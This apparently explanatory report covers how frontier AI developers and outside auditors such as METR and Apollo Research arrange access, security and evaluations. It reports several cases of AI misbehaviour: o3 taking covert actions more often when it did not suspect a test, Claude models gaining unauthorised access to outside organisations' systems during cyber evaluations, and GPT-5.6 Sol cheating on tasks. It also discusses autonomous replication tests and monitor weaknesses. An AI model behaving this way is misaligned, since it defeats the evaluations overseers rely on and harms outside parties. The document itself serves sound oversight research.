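# How frontier AI developers and third-party safety auditors work together

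## Who audits frontier AI developers, and how did the arrangements begin?

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the limit of current capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Before a developer releases a model, its own staff test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a pathogen or breaking into a computer network. Since 2023, several developers have also let outside organisations do some of that testing. A few have also let outsiders read internal documents or check the company's written case about how much risk its models pose. An outside body that does this work is a third-party auditor, though most of these bodies call themselves evaluators or assessors. METR, the best known of them, has said that its early work was not auditing.

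The reason for using outside auditors is that a developer, though it knows most about its own models, has a commercial interest in a favourable verdict. An outsider may be free of that interest but usually cannot see enough to judge. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) bases its whole proposal on this problem. The paper is the fullest description of the field so far, but it also argues for more auditing, and several of its authors work for the auditors METR, Apollo Research or Transluce.

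### The organisations

Inside the developer, the auditor's counterpart is a safety team. Its members run the company's own tests and contribute to the system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, risks and safeguards. They sometimes use tests that outsiders built. OpenAI's staff, for example, tried the model GPT-4o on a selection of METR's machine-learning engineering tasks, and reported in the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) that it succeeded in none of ten trials. So an auditor's name in a system card does not always mean that the auditor tested the model. (In this case METR also ran an evaluation of its own.)

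METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has the longest record of the non-profit auditors. It measures how much a model can do by itself on long tasks, and whether AI systems could speed up AI research. Apollo Research tests for deception and scheming, where a model pursues a hidden aim while appearing to cooperate. SecureBio assesses biological risks. Transluce emphasises white-box evaluation, which examines a model's internal computations as well as its answers. Redwood Research comes from the related field of designing safeguards that should hold even if the model is untrustworthy.

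These organisations are small. Brundage and colleagues estimated that METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20 around the start of 2026, and guessed that the specialised non-profits and government institutes together employed a few hundred people on frontier AI.

Some auditors are businesses. Irregular, called Pattern Labs until 2025, tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Goodfire studies what goes on inside neural networks and sells tools for doing so. Faculty is a British AI firm owned by the consulting group Accenture. Developers also hire conventional auditors to certify their ordinary information security. Conventional security auditing is a mature field, but it offers much less help with problems specific to AI, such as protecting a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy).

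Governments have their own institutes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. It has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, making it larger than METR and Apollo Research combined. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has far less money. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute and is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Department of Commerce.

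### Evaluation, red-teaming and audit

People in the field use these words loosely, and a good deal of early confusion came from that.

An evaluation measures something and reports the result as a score or a description. The developer need not have claimed anything beforehand, and the evaluator need not decide whether the developer has behaved properly. For example, before OpenAI released its model o3 in April 2025, Pattern Labs measured how well the model could evade detection, exploit software flaws and attack a simulated network. OpenAI reported this in a 2025 survey of developers' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit.

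In red-teaming, people act as attackers to find a system's weaknesses. According to METR's *Updates*, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research finished three weeks of red-teaming at OpenAI in October 2026. They tested the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour, and found several new weaknesses.

In an audit in the strict sense, the auditor checks a developer's claims against a stated standard, sees evidence that the public cannot see, and has a right to report the outcome. The closest example from before 2026 is METR's review, published in October 2025, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR examined the method and evidence behind Anthropic's argument, including evaluation results, deployment information and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits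 at the lowest of their four proposed levels of assurance, but they also hold that frontier AI auditing, as they define it, does not yet exist. These statements conflict less than they seem to, because METR could test Anthropic's own argument but had no settled outside standard to test it against.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit as a separate function within the company that reports directly to the board, so that it can judge managers' work without answering to them. Banks and listed companies routinely have such departments. At a frontier developer, internal auditors might check whether the access controls on an unreleased model work in daily operation, or whether the committee that approves releases can actually stop one. These examples are hypothetical, because in December 2025 Gomez and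 colleagues saw little evidence that assurance of any kind covered developers' governance and organisational controls, as opposed to particular models and safeguards.

### History: the pilots of 2023

The arrangements began at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small American non-profit, where Beth Barnes led a team under the name ARC Evals. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team early access to GPT-4 and Claude. In a 2023 interview, *Crash Testing GPT-4*, Barnes said she wanted someone to check that potentially very dangerous systems were safe before they were built, and certainly before anyone connected them to the internet.

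The team concentrated on one danger, which it called autonomous replication, meaning that a model could survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. According to ARC Evals' website, researchers put the model in a loop that repeatedly prompted it for its next action, and gave it the means to run code on a remote server and control a web browser. They then gave it a task, such as installing an open-source language model on the server. If a proposed action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and sent back the result, but if it could cause real-world harm, they simulated the result. For example, when the model tried to send an email, a member of the team received it and replied in the recipient's place. When the model got stuck, the researchers made small changes to its instructions to see whether it could then continue.

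In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI wrote that ARC, in preliminary experiments, had found the versions of GPT-4 it evaluated ineffective at autonomous replication. Barnes reported in *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4* (March 2023) that the models could complete several of the component steps, including simple web browsing and getting humans to do things for them, but not reliably.

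A finding that a model cannot do something is only as reliable as the effort to bring the ability out. The effort here had two large gaps. ARC could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on the task), which is an obvious way to improve a poor first result. It also did not have the version that OpenAI eventually released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. OpenAI admitted both gaps in print, and wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning. Barnes herself called the testing "insufficient for many reasons".

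ARC Evals became an independent non-profit at the end of 2023 and took the name METR. By then a belief had spread among people who follow AI safety that METR monitored all the leading developers and would speak out if it saw anything alarming. The belief had some basis, since Barnes had presented ARC as a "third-party evaluator" in partnership with leading developers, and the old website had suggested that it might one day certify companies as safe.

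METR later corrected the record, writing that nobody should consider it to have audited GPT-4 or Claude. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations that had provided no meaningful oversight. METR had worked under confidentiality agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was no formal expectation that its results would inform the decision to release a model, and it had lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation. METR added that its first priority was the science of evaluation, which did not require it to be an auditor, but that it would welcome formal arrangements with commitments on access, which it did not have at the time.

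METR's lack of a right to disclose its findings did the most to distort the public's understanding. If METR had found something dangerous in 2023, it could not have said so without the developer's permission. Its silence was therefore not evidence that nothing was wrong, though many people found it reassuring.

### History: the gap of 2023 and 2024

After the pilots, little happened for more than a year. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, reviewed the developers' disclosures and concluded that METR seemed to have had no special access since the first half of 2023. He found only one recent case of a developer sharing a model with an outside evaluator before release. Google DeepMind had given the UK institute access, which he judged minimal. After the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the press had reported that the leading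 companies promised to share models with the UK institute before release. He found no specific commitment behind those reports and suspected they were mistaken.

He was strict about what counted. Developers did invite outside experts to red-team their models, but he guessed that this meant several people each spending about ten hours on open-ended probing, while a specialist evaluation team would bring tests that had taken it roughly 10,000 hours to develop. Both figures are guesses, but open-ended probing is a different kind of work from running tests developed in advance.

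The survey had a flaw, which he corrected. Google had in fact described outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro in some detail. The testers, some of whom worked on it full time, had several weeks of black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs, and they could switch off the safety filters. He also had only public information, so he may have missed private testing. But METR's own dated list of its work supports his main point. It has an entry for GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023, and the next model evaluation listed is of GPT-4o in August 2024, almost seventeen months later.

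Anthropic said that its collaboration with METR had required significant science and engineering support on its own side, but did not say why. Someone who had worked on the project under its confidentiality agreement later offered an explanation, though it is one person's recollection and remains unconfirmed. According to this person, Anthropic was rebuilding the systems that ran its models, which made it hard to give METR a fast, reliably available model with proper access restrictions. Both organisations were also growing quickly, so their contact people kept changing. The person did not consider any of these problems a lasting obstacle. Once the set-up exists, they said, giving an evaluator access takes very little effort, though it requires some trust that the evaluator will not leak secrets or damage the company's reputation without cause. They proposed that if ten people at a developer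 can use a model, at least one person at METR should be able to use it too.

Developers gave other reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a reporter that testing before deployment was a nice idea but very difficult to implement. Sam Bowman, a researcher at the same company, pointed to a shortage of outside evaluators. He wrote that Anthropic could not by itself supply one or preferably several widely respected outside organisations able to judge such questions competently. An employee of one developer reportedly said in private that outside evaluators were very slow, and that the company's own people were far better at drawing out what a model could do. That last remark is hearsay, but it has some merit, because the people who train a model know it best, and ARC's difficulties with GPT-4 show how much a tester loses without the developer's tools.

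METR conceded that it was short of staff and could not promise thorough evaluations of every leading developer's models at short notice, which it agreed was annoying for them. It also did not want to dominate the field and keep competitors out, and it was wary of lending its name to assurances it could not back. But it insisted that the developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise. Much useful work would have taken METR little labour, such as commenting on a draft safety policy, going through a checklist of good evaluation practice, or placing one of its employees inside a developer to observe (the idea behind the embedded auditors of 2026). A member of SecureBio's staff wrote at the time that the group would also like to test models for biological risk before release, but that unless government stepped in it had to wait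 for individual developers to arrange it. This is evidence against the view that no competent evaluators were available, at least for biology.

### History: from the US agreements to the end of 2025

The US government made the arrangements more formal on 29 August 2024. In *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, NIST announced that the institute had signed separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. Each set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the companies would do joint research on how to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the companies.

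Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the memoranda were not legally binding. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) reported the agreements in the context of a growing push to regulate catastrophic risks from AI, including a disputed bill in California. Given this timing, the companies may have cooperated voluntarily to show that regulation was unnecessary, though there is no direct evidence that either reasoned this way.

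The British and American institutes went on to test Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, their tests included tasks from METR, which had said it wanted to build tests that governments and other evaluators could run.

During 2025, outside testing became a regular item in system cards, at least at some companies. OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute a list of five outside bodies that tested o3. The US institute tested the model's cyber and biological capabilities. The UK institute covered those areas as well as chemistry and autonomy, and also received an early version of the safeguards. METR measured general autonomous capabilities, Pattern Labs tested for cyberattack capabilities, and Apollo Research tested for scheming and strategic deception. These assessors had access to early checkpoints (saved versions of the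 unfinished model) and to the final release candidates, which ARC had not had for GPT-4. The longest that any of them had continuous access was somewhat over two weeks.

Other developers did less or disclosed less. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no outside testing before release. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI said it intended to share its model with independent organisations but preferred not to name them. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions third-party assessments without identifying who made them.

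METR's list shows the change of pace. For 2025 it includes six model evaluations marked as partnerships with the developers and two reviews of developers' own risk work, one for OpenAI and one for Anthropic. Three more entries are evaluations of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, done without company involvement. METR's evaluations resumed in August 2024, two months before it announced a large new philanthropic grant, so money for more staff cannot be the whole explanation. The timing fits METR's account of the bottlenecks better than the developers', but only loosely, since METR may well have been hiring before the grant and its tests had improved in the meantime.

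Testing had increased, but most outside evaluators at the end of 2025 still had only the same access as the public. Brundage and colleagues report that the few with early access rarely had more than a few weeks and often had only days. They list problems that would have been familiar in 2023: query limits so low that they crippled the work, software errors that appeared only after hours of running a test, and model updates halfway through an evaluation that made the earlier results useless. When its computers were overloaded, a provider might also substitute a weaker version of the model without telling the tester. The contracts remained confidential, and each developer negotiated its own. In December 2025 eight organisations, among them METR, Transluce, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to work out shared standards for dealing with developers.

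## What can a developer let an auditor see, and what can the auditor conclude from it?

A developer can give an auditor access to far more than the public interface that most outside evaluators had at the end of 2025. This can include unreleased models, documents, data, internal systems, staff and time. Each addition lets the auditor test a claim it previously had to take on trust.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines many of the terms used to describe an auditor's access. With white-box access, unlike black-box access, an auditor can examine the model's internal workings: its weights, its activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) and its gradients (which show how a small change to an input or a weight would change the result). Grey-box access is anything in between. "Outside-the-box" access means information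 about how the developer built, tested and deployed the model, such as code, training data and internal test results. An auditor needs access to the model to run tests on it and documents to check how the developer filtered its training data, but may have only one of the two.

### What each kind of access can test

The most limited form of access is the public interface. An auditor can use it to check claims about the product as customers get it, such as that it refuses to help make a pathogen. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), which defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, points out that the results reflect how the system behaves in practice. But when a model refuses, the auditor cannot tell whether it lacks the knowledge or is withholding it. Testing a product already on sale also comes too late to affect the decision to release it.

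Access to a version without safeguards helps an auditor tell whether a model can't do a dangerous task or is refusing to. The developer can provide a "helpful-only" model, which hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, and can switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that screen prompts and answers. If this version still fails at the task, the auditor has some evidence that the model can't do it. The auditor also needs the protected version to test whether the safeguards work. For its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restrictions.

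METR also had access to the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, which developers often hide from ordinary users. This reasoning may help an auditor determine why a model did something, such as whether a low score came from inability, a refusal or a deliberate attempt to do badly. But it may be incomplete. Casper and colleagues noted that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached them.

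Safety training can suppress an ability without removing it. An auditor who is allowed to fine-tune the model can check whether the ability comes back. This tests a claim that the developer has removed dangerous knowledge, and shows what someone who stole the weights might achieve. It does not show how often the unaltered model would misbehave. If the ability doesn't come back, that is weak evidence that it is gone unless the developer helped with the fine-tuning, because the developer's staff may have spent weeks or months finding the right settings.

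Checkpoints let an auditor follow a behaviour through training. If the finished model never deceives anyone in tests, but earlier versions did until the developer began to penalise it, the auditor has reason to ask whether training removed the tendency or taught the model to hide it, though the checkpoints alone won't show which. Evaluators often receive a checkpoint because the final model does not exist yet. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that results from the checkpoint no longer apply.

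Internal activations can reveal information that does not appear in the model's output. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of answers, but with access to activations, it can train a simple classifier to predict from them whether the user is conservative or liberal. If no classifier can do this, that is fairly strong evidence that the model is not adjusting its answers to the user's politics. If one can, the auditor knows that the information is present but not whether the model uses it.

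Training data shows what a model had the chance to learn. An auditor can use it to check a claim that the developer filtered out hazardous biology, or to find out whether test questions leaked into the training set and inflated the scores. Reward records show what behaviour training reinforced, which helps the auditor judge whether good test results are meaningful. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* discusses whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment by removing the visible symptoms while the underlying problem remains. Neither data nor rewards show what the model learned, so the auditor still has to test it. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no frontier developer that appeared to have given outside evaluators more than high-level information about training data.

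Monitoring logs record what a model has done in real use or in the developer's own tests. An auditor can use them to check a claim that there have been no serious incidents. Rereading old records can uncover incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company went back through its evaluation transcripts and found three in which a Claude model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. Logs don't show anything the developer failed to record. If a monitor raised no alarms, there may have been no incident, or the monitor may have missed one.

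An auditor who sees internal documents can compare what a developer has published with what it knew. The auditor can also learn from staff whether people follow the written procedures. But a document may describe a safeguard that nobody switched on, and an employee may be mistaken or have reasons to sound reassuring. Sometimes the developer offers an attestation instead. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. The attestation put OpenAI's claim on record, but METR could not check it.

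Auditors have begun to combine these kinds of access. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a risk assessment that drew on the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how the companies used them.

### The Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues

Since developers grant access in so many combinations, a statement that an auditor "had access before release" means very little. Charnock and colleagues proposed a common way to describe it. They separate three aspects: access to the model, information about the model, and time. They divide the information into training data, deployment settings, the developer's own evaluations, and safeguards. From these they build three Access Levels. (These differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which grade how much confidence a whole audit supports.)

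| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought and the option of switching off classifiers | Topics in the training data, system prompt, assertions about internal tests, fairly detailed account of safeguards | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, log-probabilities and classifier responses | Adds methods of internal tests and more deployment settings | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
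| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, more flexible fine-tuning and full access to classifiers | Adds contents of datasets, full internal reports and filter thresholds | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

Log-probabilities show the probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. They give an auditor more information per question, so the auditor needs fewer samples for a reliable estimate.

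The last column refers to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, whose signatories commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define this in detail, but it lists three standards that could satisfy it, and Charnock and colleagues match one access level to each. They present this as their own reading and say the Code leaves room for disagreement. They also warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

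The match is weakest at the lowest level, AL1, which describes what the Code asks for better than what developers do, at least on the time allowed. The Code's "best practice" means techniques that developers generally accept, and it treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about one week each, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that appeared to have given anyone more than 20 days. AL2 is also something of a composite. Its examples come from different developers and years, and they don't show that any one auditor ever had all of this access at once.

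Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had piloted white-box access (AL3) on a closed model. But Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) state in *Double Blind Evals* that many evaluators receive model weights for certain high-stakes tests. These evaluators tend to have deep relationships with the model's owner, they add, giving the example of evaluators who are its employees. The two papers may therefore be counting different groups of evaluators.

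More of one aspect of access can sometimes make up for less of another. For example, log-probabilities save an auditor time. But a large set of documents is of little use to an auditor with only a week to read it, and some flaws, such as a backdoor (a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave), are very hard to find without looking inside the model, even with the whole training set.

### The argument about black-box audits

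When Casper and colleagues argued against black-box audits in January 2024, outside auditors of leading models had, as far as the public knew, only black-box access and limited documentation. Companies had an interest in keeping access limited. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over a draft of its AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system, such as testing inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code.

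Casper and colleagues replied that a model accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which to try, and so miss failures that only unusual inputs trigger. A developer that knows the test can also adjust the model's answers to it without fixing the flaw. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, instead of trying inputs one after another. An auditor who understands the model's internal mechanism may even find evidence that a failure will not occur, whereas black-box tests can only show that one does.

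The paper's evidence was stronger for image models than for language models. White-box attacks dominated research on image models, but the paper acknowledges that some black-box methods were competitive against language models and that people had written some of the most effective prompts by hand. Three of its authors were also from Apollo Research, an auditor with an obvious use for deeper access. The paper's more modest conclusion, that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had, does not depend on which attacks work best or on who wrote the paper.

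An auditor who reads a sample of outputs can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs with probability p in each transcript, independently of the others, the chance of finding at least one case in n transcripts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a behaviour that occurs in 1 of 10,000 transcripts, an auditor has about a 26% chance of seeing it at least once in 3,000 transcripts and about a 95% chance in 30,000. An auditor who reads 3,000 transcripts and finds nothing can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. If a company's agents complete a million tasks a day, a rate just below that would mean almost a thousand cases daily.

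These figures assume that transcripts are independent, and they may be too optimistic if that is wrong. Suppose transcripts come in batches of 100 from the same long task, and the behaviour affects either a whole batch or none of it, with 1 batch in 10,000 affected. An auditor who reads 3,000 transcripts in complete batches has examined only 30 independent cases. The auditor's chance of finding the behaviour falls from 26% to 0.3%, and rises to only about 3% with 30,000 transcripts. Drawing transcripts at random from the entire log would restore most of the original odds, but a selection made by the developer might not.

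The formula also assumes that the reader recognises the behaviour every time. If the reader misses half of the cases, the 26% falls to 14% and the 95% falls to 78%. It also assumes that the behaviour is as common in the transcripts the auditor reads as in real use. If the model behaves well whenever its input looks like a test, an auditor could read 30 million test transcripts and find nothing.

This last possibility, known as evaluation awareness, is the basis of the newer argument for white-box access. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), by Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), takes its main experiment from a joint project between Apollo and OpenAI on the model o3. Researchers edited the model's chain of thought while it worked. Removing reasoning about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions (misbehaviour that the model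 concealed) from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such reasoning lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. So the model's belief about being tested affected its behaviour, and an ordinary black-box test would have understated the problem.

Auditors can't rely on reading the chain of thought, because models don't always write such suspicions down. Apollo cites Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview, in which the written reasoning showed evaluation awareness 0.8% of the time, but tools that read internal activations detected unwritten awareness 6.5% of the time. When Anthropic suppressed the internal representations linked to awareness in that model and in Claude Opus 4.6, certain kinds of misaligned behaviour increased somewhat.

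Apollo therefore asks that outside evaluators get access to, at a minimum, raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, and activations. It also asks that they get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers had, unless the developer can show that outsiders do not need it.

The o3 result is good evidence that evaluation awareness matters, but it required only the ability to edit the model's reasoning, which is well short of full white-box access. The case for access to activations depends more on Anthropic's figures. These come from the developer's own, still experimental tools, and an internal sign that a model suspects a test does not prove that the suspicion changed its behavior. Outsiders cannot check the figures without the access Apollo is asking for, which is perhaps the best argument for parity. Apollo goes further than its evidence when it says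 that evaluators must assume awareness always materially affects black-box results. In the o3 experiment, the model still took covert actions in more than one run in ten when its reasoning about tests was left intact, so ordinary testing would have caught many of them.

### What developers fear

A developer's weights cost a huge amount to produce, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its safeguards. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Auditors can pose some risk even without the weights. Charnock and colleagues point out that someone with access to log-probabilities may be able to work out details of a model's size and architecture.

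Auditors could also leak a developer's secrets to its rivals, because the same few auditors work for several competing developers. An evaluator who has seen how one company solved a problem cannot entirely forget it while advising another. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may be the greater danger, since developers regularly recruit from each other and an auditor can be bound by contract and professional rules. In the best-documented recent case of insider theft, US prosecutors in 2025 charged a former Google engineer with stealing trade secrets about the data centres where the company trains its AI. But auditors add to the risk from employees, and every outside organisation with access gives an attacker another way in. Alger (2026), in *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest*, relayed reports that an unauthorised group might have reached Claude Mythos Preview,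 which Anthropic had restricted to selected partners because it was good at finding software vulnerabilities. Those reports were unconfirmed and did not concern an audit.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, is the fullest survey of these risks. It draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, with support from Google. It lists seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, manipulation of the model, bypassing of safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after it should have ended. It also rates how much each of seven types of access contributes to each risk.

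In Hurel and colleagues' ratings, permission to alter a model's internals is the most dangerous type of access, since someone who has it could insert a backdoor or remove the safety controls. Read-only access to the internals scores high for the risk of theft and accidental exposure. Every type of access carries some risk, and even ordinary querying scores high for the risk that someone bypasses safeguards. Hurel and colleagues describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical, and most of their real-world examples don't involve auditors.

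To reduce the risks, Hurel and colleagues recommend familiar measures from computer security. Auditors should get only the access that their task requires, and their credentials should expire automatically. Contracts should require them to destroy data afterwards and report any breach. The developer is responsible for every technical control, and shares responsibility with the auditor for most procedures and all contract terms. Hurel and colleagues also adopt the Access Levels of Charnock and colleagues, but put the raw chain of thought at AL2 instead of AL1. An auditor promised "AL1 access" would therefore need to check which definition applies.

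### Secure rooms and secure chips

One old solution is for the auditor to work on the developer's premises. Casper and colleagues compared this to International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visiting nuclear facilities. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) called on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format", but in 2026 auditors' employees began working inside developers.

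The newer solution is a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer chip that keeps its contents encrypted even from the company that owns the machine. It can also keep the auditor's test questions hidden from the developer, who might otherwise train on them, even by accident.

In the process Trask and colleagues describe, one side starts the enclave in a data centre. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of all the software running inside, and each side checks it against published code to make sure the software won't copy its secrets out. Then the developer uploads the model, the auditor uploads its questions, and the test runs only if both approve. The auditor receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down.

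Anthropic, the UK institute and the non-profit OpenMined took part in an early trial in 2024. According to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019, and the test data had five rows. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) still presents the trial as a successful demonstration of shared control over the evaluation of frontier models. In their own, more realistic pilot, Trask and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a proprietary model, on private questions from the industry consortium MLCommons and, in a second test, from Singapore's AI safety institute.

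Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe it will not conspire with the data centre's owner. In this pilot, Google owned both the model and the data centre, and it employs many of the paper's authors. The auditors got only scores, as in any black-box test, but their questions were better protected.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, proposes using the same kind of hardware for deeper access. An auditor would study signals from inside the model through a standard interface that never reveals the weights, and a controlled exit would limit how much information could leave. According to the paper, the hardware is ready for use, but the interface is only a design and still has to be built and tested. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes a general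 gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what is in place.

### METR's precautions and its security incidents

For now, protecting a developer's secrets depends largely on how careful the auditor's staff are. Under the rules METR described in February 2026, it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed, and labels documents and chat channels so that staff don't have to remember the level. Each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", which staff use even in private with colleagues who know which model it refers to. Only the researchers on an evaluation can query the model or see its answers.

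New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. The policy also warns them against less obvious slips, such as betting on public prediction markets about things they may have inside knowledge of, or confirming that METR does *not* have access to something, since a few such denials would reveal what it does have access to. Because the rules let so few people see an evaluation, fewer colleagues can spot mistakes in it.

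In August METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. The first began in March, when a researcher with no access to sensitive material put an AI-written application on a personal cloud server. An error in the application disabled its login check, and attackers stole a key for using publicly available models. Over three weeks they used about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its normal work also involves very heavy use and frequent error messages. There was also no way at the time to set a spending limit on that kind of key.

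The second incident came in May. After a tip-off, METR found that attackers were systematically probing its public systems and trying to phish its staff, possibly to gain access to frontier models. During the same period, METR had accidentally left a way for outsiders to query one of its databases. The database should have held only data about public models, but it also held some sensitive model data by mistake. An independent researcher found and reported the flaw. METR believes that the attackers never exploited it and that attackers obtained no sensitive information in either incident. This is METR's own account, although an outside security firm validated its findings on the March theft.

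Developers can fairly cite these incidents as evidence that an auditor is itself a target, with weaknesses that its written policy did not prevent. But no secrets are known to have leaked, and part of the loss in March came from a missing control on the developer's side. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public applications from its internal systems and made plans to recruit a full-time security engineer. These measures are a considerable expense for an organisation with a few dozen staff, and a smaller auditor seeking the same access might not be able to afford them.

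## How do auditors and developers' safety teams work together on an assessment?

Once a developer has agreed to give an auditor access, the two sides have to decide what question the auditor will answer, exchange documents, fix technical faults and argue about the draft. Most of the public record of this work concerns METR, which tests models before release and reviews the reports in which developers argue that their models pose little risk. Since 2026 it has also assessed several companies at once. METR or the developer wrote nearly all of these accounts, and neither has much reason to publish one about an assessment that broke down.

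### Testing a model before its release

METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026. OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint, the "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought through an API, which lets METR's programs send requests to a model on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI had also given METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, its tool for letting a model work through long tasks such as programming. A second document updated OpenAI's answers on the main claims in a questionnaire from METR's industry-wide risk assessment earlier that year.

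The set-up guide addresses a practical problem, which is that a tester who runs a model with poor software or too small a budget could report that it can't do something its users will soon manage. To work on a long task, a model needs a harness, which is software that gives it instructions and tools, tracks what it has done and lets it retry failed steps. A model may finish a task in one harness but not in another. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5.5, which did better in cyber tests when the harness condensed a long session so that the model kept the details it needed. Performance also depends on the budget of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and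 performance was still rising at the highest budget.

OpenAI gives evaluators guidance on how to get a model's best performance. It also asks anyone measuring its models' capabilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, since users are likely to use the same interface. ARC had no comparable guidance when it tested GPT-4 in 2023. But the auditor is now relying on the developer's advice about how to test its own product. If the guidance left out a setting that made the model much stronger, an outsider would have trouble noticing.

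METR has a partial defence because it runs the same set of tasks on every company's models, using a few harnesses it chose itself. OpenAI approves of a fixed set-up like this for comparing models, since differences in scores then come from the models rather than from changes in the measurement, but it warns that a standard harness can understate the best a model can do. An auditor who wants both a fair comparison and a realistic upper limit on what a model can do has to test it in more than one way, and auditors often lack the time.

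METR first measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. The result depended on how METR treated cheating, meaning that the model exploited a flaw in the test or used a method the task forbade. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting runs with cheating as failures, as METR normally does, gave a time horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding them gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave an estimate of more than 270 hours, far beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

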